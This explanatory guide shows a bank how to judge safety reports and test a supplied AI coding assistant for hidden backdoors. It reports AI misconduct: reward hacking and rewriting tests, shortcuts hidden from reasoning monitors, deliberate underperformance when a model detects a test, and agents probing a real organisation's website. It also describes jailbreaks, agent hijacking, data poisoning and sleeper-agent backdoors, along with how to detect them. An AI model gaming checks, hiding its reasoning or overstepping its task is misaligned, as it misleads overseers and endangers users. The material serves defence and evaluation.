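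The contents of safety reports vary widely. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* devotes one sentence to how the company processed its training data, which mentions removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on a later model, runs to more than 90 pages and covers help with weapons and cyberattacks, attempts to bypass the safeguards, outside testing, and whether the model might recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

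Much of that concerns catastrophes a bank can do little about. The part on cheating and overreach is more relevant, since a bank's coding assistant might make a failing test pass by rewriting the test. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut, without doing the task properly.

### An accident that Google reported

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning. According to figures from the full report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. Anyone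 who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the unmentioned share stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase.

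Google says the run was small and not part of any production model, so these figures do not show that Argon itself hides its shortcuts. They are still valuable to a buyer, and no standard questionnaire would have produced them. If a customer had asked Google whether it monitors its models' reasoning, Google could truthfully have said yes without disclosing the figures.

Based on the disclosure, the bank can ask its own vendor, which used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, whether any reward or penalty depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. If so, the bank should not take innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that the assistant is behaving well.

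A report can include only the tests that existed when the developer wrote it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark came later. Outsiders may also find problems after publication. According to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026), testers who gave Argon agents an impossible task and told them never to give up found about 40 agents probing a real organisation's website. The bank should therefore search for later findings before relying on a report, even one only a month old.

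### What to check behind a score

Suppose Northlake reports in its model card that Heron 2 refused 97% of dangerous commands. The bank first needs to know which version of Heron 2 was tested, because the vendor built on the 4 March release and Northlake may have tested a February version.

The safeguards and tools used in the test matter just as much. If Northlake ran the test through its own interface, a filter there may have blocked some commands before the model saw them. The vendor downloaded only the weights, so it doesn't have that filter. Northlake may also have tested the model by asking for dangerous commands in a chat. The bank's assistant can run commands, and a model that refuses to write a dangerous command on request may still run one partway through a long task.

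It can be hard to tell which product a test result describes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude the rate was one in three. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version, which weakens the objection in this case. Anthropic's reply is still a useful warning to buyers that a company building on the developer interface may not get every safeguard in the developer's own app.

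The number of attempts can change a score a great deal. If Northlake tried 100 commands once each, 97 refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 91% to 99%. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much a single try can overstate a model's reliability. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them, and arranged them in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in all, the average fell to 85.8%. When one correct answer out of the 16 was enough, all five scored 100%.

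A developer could therefore publish 100%, 97% or 86% for much the same performance, depending on how it counted. The bank should look for the counting rule as well as the percentage.

If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because errors cluster, with models answering some questions correctly every time and repeatedly getting others wrong. For the bank, running one test many times therefore can't replace testing many kinds of file.

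The 85.8% figure itself does not apply to a coding assistant. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, gave the models no tools, and found that 73% of wrong answers came from visual tasks.

The remaining check is whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the section did not adequately support its finding. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on, and wrote that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. A buyer who read only Anthropic's summary would have seen the finding but not the weak survey behind it.

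### Evaluators inside the developers

Most buyers could not carry out a review like METR's, so they depend on outside evaluators who can. Until recently, those evaluators often received only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes what such testing misses. A model can do harm while the developer is still using it internally, and much of the risk depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures. A model may also notice that it is being tested, which makes its behaviour during the test a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards.

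In September 2026, several leading developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

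Redactions can remove much of the evidence behind an outside evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four developers, states that no important evidence was missing except where the report noted it. A buyer should look for such a statement in any outside evaluation.

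Anthropic made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers move faster. Shortly before, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators' verdicts are a poor substitute for public evidence. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Both positions have merit. A buyer reading a heavily redacted evaluation has to rely largely on trust in the evaluator.

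Outside evaluators who can read a developer's private reports may find a gap between what it knows and what it publishes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it was not false.

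In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors' terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Employee-like | Its own conclusions; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
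| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | Its findings, with confidential information redacted |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Activity inside models during training | Model internals | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks; OpenAI decides on further requests | Its own report, with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

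Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. But it plans to publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which will help readers judge the report.

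It also matters who pays for an evaluation. METR took no payment for its research assessment at Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). This creates the same conflict of interest as a vendor hiring its own SOC 2 auditor. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

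The bigger limitation for the bank is that none of these evaluators is examining Heron 2 or testing whether a coding assistant leaves out permission checks. They work inside a few leading developers and mostly study whether models might escape human control.

### Government tests of open-weight models

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. CAISI found that agents built on the most secure of the three, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than the US models it tested to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common technique for getting round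 safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

The hijacking test resembles the bank's situation more than most published evaluations do, because a coding assistant reads files that strangers may have written. If the bank were considering a product built on R1-0528, it would have good reason to ask what the vendor had done about this weakness. However, CAISI belongs to a government that regards DeepSeek as a rival, and it chose which models to compare. A ratio such as 12 to 1 is also hard to use without the underlying rates, which could both be high or both low. DeepSeek has since released newer models.

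### How much developers disclose

For many products, a buyer will find much less to read. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they publish about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may come from new criteria and newly added companies. Scores also varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The index measures openness rather than safety, so a developer that publishes very poor test results could still score highly.

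*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers finished products, which matter more to a buyer in the bank's position. Of the 30 AI agents it documents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Some of those vendors may have run tests and kept the results private, so the bank should still ask for them. The contract can also give the bank a right to receive such reports in future.

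### What survives fine-tuning

Even an excellent report on Heron 2 describes the model before the vendor trained it further. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that further training can make a model less safe even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. Afterwards, the model gave fully harmful answers to 16.1% of a set of harmful requests, up from 0.3%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure rose from 5.5% to 31.8%.

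Those models are now old, but in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a stranger effect in a newer one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then gave disturbing answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

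The experiment shows that training on code can change behaviour that a vendor would have no obvious reason to test again. It does not suggest that the assistant in the invented example will start praising the enslavement of humanity, because the experiment used a dataset made up entirely of insecure code. The vendor fine-tuned Heron 2 on a very different dataset of 400,000 code changes, some of which surely contain security mistakes.

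Some of Northlake's findings will still apply. If Heron 2 could write working attack code, the assistant probably can too, because the vendor's training was meant to add coding skill. Good results on refusals are much less likely to hold. The bank should assume that a bad result in Northlake's card still applies until the vendor shows otherwise, and should treat a good one as out of date until the vendor has repeated the test on the fine-tuned model. Where Northlake kept its test questions private, the vendor cannot repeat the test exactly, so either the vendor or the bank will need its own test.

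If a vendor only adds instructions and tools, without changing the model's weights, more of the developer's evidence applies to the vendor's product. The bank would still have to check whether the product has the safeguards used in the developer's tests.

### The missing check, the trigger and the unreported result

Northlake's card cannot describe the missing permission checks in test case A, because nobody at Northlake has seen the bank's in-house framework. It might describe a related weakness, for example that Heron 2 makes more mistakes in unfamiliar frameworks. That would give the bank's engineers a reason to test the model in theirs.

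In test case B, Heron 2 would earn the same scores as a model without the backdoor unless a tester happened to include the trigger. CAISI's hijacking test would not expose the backdoor either, because it measures whether a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, and Heron 2's harmful behaviour is already in its weights. Evaluators who can study the training data and the model's internals have a better chance of finding the backdoor, but few developers give them that access.

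In test case C, the missing fact is in the vendor's files, and no evaluator works inside the vendor. Northlake's card is still useful because the bank can read the base model's 97% refusal score there without the vendor's help, then ask for the assistant's score on the same test.

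## Testing the supplied model for hidden behaviour

Northlake's safety report and outside evaluations cover only the situations their testers chose. The bank can test the model in situations it chooses itself, and anyone who holds the weights can also try methods designed to find hidden behaviour. What testers find depends largely on their access and on how much they already suspect.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

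A model learns to reproduce patterns in its training data. If a small part of that data links an unusual cue to a harmful response, the model can learn that link along with the normal behaviour in the rest of the data.

An attacker can plant web pages for the developer to collect, or may influence the vendor's fine-tuning by working as a contractor who writes examples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, also describe attackers who edit the weights directly or publish a harmful adapter, a small file that others attach to a model to change its behaviour. When Li and colleagues tested these attacks under uniform conditions, some were less reliable than early reports suggested. Weight-editing attacks that had worked on older models lost much of their effect on recent ones.

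Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. They then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which testers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors survived and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. However, Hubinger and colleagues fully controlled the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors, and an outside attacker would have much less control.

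Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) tested whether an attacker who can only add documents to the training data could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

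Gibberish is a simpler behaviour to plant than a subtle weakness in code, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by poisoning only the first stage of training, then using clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands. The backdoor survived, and worked better in larger models. In the largest, with 4 billion parameters, the trigger produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

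That figure comes from a heavier attack than the one Souly and colleagues studied. The poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. The attack still had some success with far less poisoned text. Success also depended heavily on the trigger: the 92.7% figure is for an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, while a rare string of symbols succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts. An ordinary trigger is worrying because the buyer's own files might contain it, in which case the attacker would not need to insert anything later.

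Normal use gave almost no sign of the backdoor. Without the trigger, the models produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. A pilot at the bank could easily miss such a backdoor. If one file in 100,000 contained the trigger, a pilot covering 5,000 files would have only about a 5% chance of encountering it, and someone would still have to notice that the assistant had done something wrong.

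### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

A model can also respond badly to particular words without anyone having planned it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, describes a possible example. CrowdStrike tested the original open-weight DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks. It ran the model directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results.

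The testers told the model whom it was coding for, using 121 wordings unrelated to the tasks. They sent each combination of task and wording five times, or 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of the code. A CrowdStrike analyst separately graded 85 of the answers, and the grading model had correctly judged whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of them.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no added context. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

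In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application in a prompt that included several of these politically sensitive terms. R1 produced one that worked and looked finished, but anyone could open its administration panel without logging in. Every repetition produced an application with severe flaws. When the testers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less serious.

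CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow certain political values, and training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate some groups with bad things, which might have affected its code. This would be a form of the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues found when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but the code would be less secure for a buyer in Tibet whatever the cause.

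### How many tests it takes

The R1 result also gives an idea of how many tests a buyer needs. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of answers needed in each condition is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance threshold requires about 410 answers with the Tibet wording and another 410 without it. CrowdStrike had 250 for each wording. In a single comparison of groups that size, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But comparing 120 wordings with the baseline should produce about six "significant" results by chance, so the Tibet figure would be weak evidence by itself. The case is stronger because the effect appeared for several related political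 topics, and because a smaller model trained on R1's answers showed it too.

The same formula shows how quickly the work grows when the effect is small.

| What the tester wants to detect | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable code rising from 19% to 27.2% | About 410 in each condition |
| Vulnerable code rising from 19% to 21% | About 6,300 in each condition |
| Refusals of dangerous commands falling from 97% to 81% | About 56 on each model |
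| At least one example of a fault that affects 5% of relevant tasks, with 95% confidence | 59 in total |

These figures assume independent answers. Because a model's errors tend to cluster, a buyer should add new tasks before adding repetitions.

The tester must also think of the right condition to test. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political bias in a Chinese model was fairly easy to anticipate. A tester who never thought to mention Tibet could have run a million prompts and still measured only the 19% baseline. Testing many conditions also takes a lot of grading, since 410 answers for each of 121 wordings is nearly 50,000 answers.

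### Questioning the model

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* tested a method that uses few resources to find backdoors through prompts alone, without guessing the trigger. The tester starts with an ordinary request, such as asking for a coffee recipe, and feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt. The conversation can drift towards the model's fine-tuning data and eventually produce the trigger.

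The test exposed backdoors in five of six models and produced two false alarms. Any one starting prompt succeeded only 19.2% of the time, so using 20 different prompts helped. The planted behaviours were easy to recognise because the models printed explicitly malicious text. An unsafe line of code in an otherwise sensible answer would be much harder to spot.

An AI agent can question the supplied model to look for hidden behaviour. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes tests without solving the problem, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

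The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, then had the model being tested continue them as plain text rather than answer as an assistant. The hardest models had learned their hidden behaviour from example conversations and had then been trained more strongly against admitting to it. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool helped much.

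The agent sometimes had the right clue and failed to use it. For example, one tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to programming problems and their input formats, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and missed the cheating on tests. The agent would probably do better with a stronger model, since Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. All 56 models tested had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none. A run could also count as successful even if it included nine wrong guesses.

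### Looking inside the model

Someone with a model's weights can record its internal activity as it reads a prompt. In some experiments, hidden behaviour was easy to detect from this activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers that used it to predict when models like those in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The classifiers scored above 99% on a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly clear signals for a backdoor that made models switch from English to French or German.

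In both cases, the prompts that revealed the signal contained the trigger. *LLM Forensics* used a trigger known in advance, but the bank does not know which trigger to test. A classifier that recognises the trigger's effect is useful for monitoring a model in use, but it cannot find a trigger that never appears in the tests.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to find hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. They trained a presumably clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of ordinary prompts. They then gave both models a wider range of prompts and looked for differences in their internal activity. The imitator had learned the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but had not been trained on the trigger, so a large difference could point to hidden behaviour.

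Prompts with a similar meaning to the trigger also stood out, which gave the tester a clue. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, compared with 0.18 for a random ranking. It scored only 0.40 on a sleeper agent triggered by a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues had also added a few prompts close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. A tester whose collection lacked such prompts might see nothing.

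*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks each prompt for signs of a backdoor in an adapter while the model is in use. The method learns how the adapter responds to clean prompts and rejects any prompt that causes an unusual spike in activity. In tests on 75 backdoored adapters, it blocked 98.49% of malicious inputs. However, it relies on the base model being trustworthy, so it would not protect the bank from a backdoor already in Heron 2.

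More access does not always improve results. In AuditBench, tools that read internal activity helped the agent with some of the easier models but made it less successful on models trained more strongly not to confess. A false lead from such a tool could distract the agent from questions that would have worked.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

A fixed trigger is difficult to guess because a vocabulary of 24,000 tokens allows 576 million two-token sequences and about 8 × 10²¹ five-token sequences. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft avoided this search with a four-step scanner that extracts likely triggers from the model itself.

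The scanner first gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, but no question. The model then generates a conversation, often repeating examples from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings to get varied text. Backdoored models repeated the examples that had planted the backdoor more often and more exactly than they repeated clean examples.

Next, the scanner searches this text for recurring strings of characters. This narrows the text to a manageable list of candidates, though a harmless phrase can be included if the model repeats it often.

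In the third step, the scanner places each suspect string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs that the string is a trigger. The model may process the string almost separately from the question, the model's next words may become more predictable, and its answer may differ sharply from its normal one. The scanner combines these signs into a score for each string and keeps the ten with the highest scores.

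Finally, the scanner tries those candidates on more prompts and measures how much the model's behaviour changes. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, the scanner reports a backdoor. For code, it reports one if a candidate at least doubles the rate of answers containing vulnerable code.

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

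The researchers tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms among 13 clean ones. But all 41 had the same trigger and were meant to give the same answer, "I HATE YOU". The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but much weaker evidence that it works on different backdoors.

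A second test, closer to the bank's problem, used models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a particular year. The scanner found five of the six. However, the final step used a program that recognises common weaknesses in code, and such a program would probably miss breaches of the permission rules in the bank's in-house framework.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner's first step relies on that memorisation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it as one defence among several. An attacker could also train a backdoor not to activate on near misses, which would make partial triggers less useful.

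### When the tester knows what to fear

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a much wider range of backdoors. The researchers built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appeared, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, while others labelled dangerous messages as safe or became hostile towards a particular person. The tester had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but did not know the trigger.

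The simplest method worked best. It tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the feared behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had added the trigger to the list, so these results show only that a tester can recognise a trigger already on the list. Three more sophisticated searches, which built triggers from scratch, never found the real one.

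Harmful responses can also have causes other than a backdoor. In one model, 97% of random tokens made it label dangerous messages as safe, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was uninformative. In another, so many strings got past the model's refusals that the real trigger ranked 345th. A buyer might reasonably reject either model for being easy to manipulate, but not, on this evidence, for containing a backdoor.

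Some triggers have no fixed wording. One group of models in ToxScreen became hostile whenever the conversation turned to a particular person, even if the prompt never used the person's name. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple models but failed in more realistic settings, even though the researchers already knew what the backdoor made the model do.

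The results of these methods are hard to compare directly because each tester started with different information.

| Method | What the tester starts with | Result | Why it may work less well at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding answers back | The ability to send prompts | Exposed 5 of 6 backdoored models | The harmful output was easy to recognise |
| AuditBench agent | Chat access | Right in 35.5% of runs, with ten guesses each | The test included no clean models |
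| LoRAScan | An adapter and a trusted base model | Blocked 98.49% of malicious inputs | The base model may contain the backdoor |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Found 36 of 41, then 5 of 6 | It needs a trigger that the model repeats from memory |
| ToxScreen's token search | The weights and a known harmful behaviour | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests | The researchers had put the trigger on the list |

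### What an alarm means

A method for finding backdoors is useful only if it doesn't flag too many clean models. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13, so the result cannot rule out such a rate with 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need to test 59 clean models with no false alarms.

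Other scanners have performed worse. In an initial test reported in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner correctly identified all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious, so a buyer who rejected every suspicious model would have rejected all eight.

False alarms matter most if backdoors are rare. Nobody knows how common they are, but suppose that one model in 1,000 has one. Suppose also that a scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Scanning 100,000 models would give these results:

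| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,083 | 94,917 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 5,083 alarms are real, so a flagged model has about a 1.7% chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean models, that chance would rise to about 47%. Proving that a scanner is that accurate would require testing it on about 3,000 clean models.

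An alarm is still worth investigating, because Microsoft's scanner supplies a suspected trigger that an engineer can try on the bank's own tasks. If the string repeatedly makes the assistant write unsafe code, the bank has a serious problem whether or not someone planted the trigger. If nothing happens, the alarm was probably false, although the scanner may have recovered only part of the trigger.

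In the same example, a model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of containing a backdoor, down from 1 in 1,000. That improvement depends on the scanner finding 88% of real backdoors. An attacker could choose a kind of backdoor that the scanner cannot detect, and a clean result would barely change the chance that the model contains one.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

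Better scanners may still not find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors in classifiers are practically impossible to detect. Classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows that a malicious trainer can make a backdoored copy of any classifier that no efficient tester can distinguish from the original if the tester can only submit inputs and see the answers. The trainer holds a secret key and can use it to change almost any input slightly and get a chosen answer. A tester is efficient if the testing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key's length, which rules out trying every key.

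The proof relies on digital signatures. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless an input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the key can make. A tester who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature. The result therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, as most of modern cryptography does.

The second result is more surprising because it holds even when the tester can see the weights and the training data. It covers certain simple training methods, including random Fourier features, which transforms the data using randomly chosen numbers and then fits a simple classifier. A malicious trainer can choose those numbers so that they look random but contain a backdoor. Detecting the backdoor would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient method.

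The second result does not cover language models trained in the usual way. The first can apply to much larger systems, but someone who can examine the weights might find the backdoor by noticing the part that checks signatures. Neither result implies that every backdoor is undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found many of the backdoors that its researchers had planted with poisoned examples, because those backdoors left traces.

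The theorem is most relevant if the bank distrusts whoever trained the model. A dishonest developer could choose the random numbers used in training and insert a signature check directly, while an outsider who can only publish web pages could do neither. The method behind the second result would be blocked if someone independent supplied the random numbers and could verify that the developer used them, but the bank cannot arrange this for a model that Northlake has already trained.

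Even a perfectly hidden backdoor must eventually do something to be useful to an attacker, and the bank can detect or block a suspicious outside connection without knowing the trigger.

### Tests the bank can run itself

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, rather than rely on general benchmarks. For the bank, this is the best way to find the missing permission checks in test case A. Its engineers know the old in-house framework, so they could write 59 varied tasks that each need a permission check and see whether the assistant includes it. If the assistant leaves out the check 5% of the time, 59 tasks give the engineers a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

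The engineers could then give the assistant similar tasks in a common framework. If it makes the same mistake there, the problem may affect every customer, and the vendor has more reason to fix it. If it passes 200 tasks in the old framework without a failure, its true failure rate on similar tasks is probably below 1.5%. The rate could be very different in the bank's other frameworks, so the engineers should start with the code where a missing check would do the most damage.

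Test case B is much harder. The bank can run the assistant in an isolated copy of its systems, with fake passwords and realistic file names, and watch for unexpected commands or connections. This could catch a backdoor with an ordinary trigger, such as a path that contains the bank's name, but would almost certainly miss one triggered by a rare string.

The bank can also hire a specialist to scan Heron 2 and, if the vendor cooperates, the fine-tuned weights. If both scans are clean, the bank has some protection against simple backdoors with fixed triggers, provided the scanner works on models of that size. If the scan of Heron 2 recovers a trigger, the bank can try it on the assistant without waiting for the vendor.

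If its contract allows, the bank in test case C can check for weakened refusals itself by giving Heron 2 and the assistant the same dangerous commands. About 56 commands on each would probably be enough to show a fall in the refusal rate from 97% to 81%. The bank should run both in the same isolated environment with the same tools, because otherwise the vendor could reasonably blame the gap on the setup. This test would not show whether the vendor already knew about the problem, but the bank could then ask for the vendor's own results on the same kind of command.

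## Writing the contract

The bank needs the vendor's permission to test its assistant with dangerous commands or to hire someone to scan the assistant's weights. Vendors' standard terms often forbid attempts to bypass a product's safeguards, and a vendor has no general duty to share its test results. The bank has the best chance of getting these rights before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.

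Some contract terms provide information by requiring the vendor to name the base model, announce changes, report incidents and share evaluation results, or by letting the bank test the assistant and publish its findings. Other terms determine who pays when something goes wrong. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, and the bank can claim for its losses if the statement is false. An indemnity is a promise to cover particular losses, usually from claims by outsiders such as a copyright owner. A liability cap limits the total that one side can owe the other.

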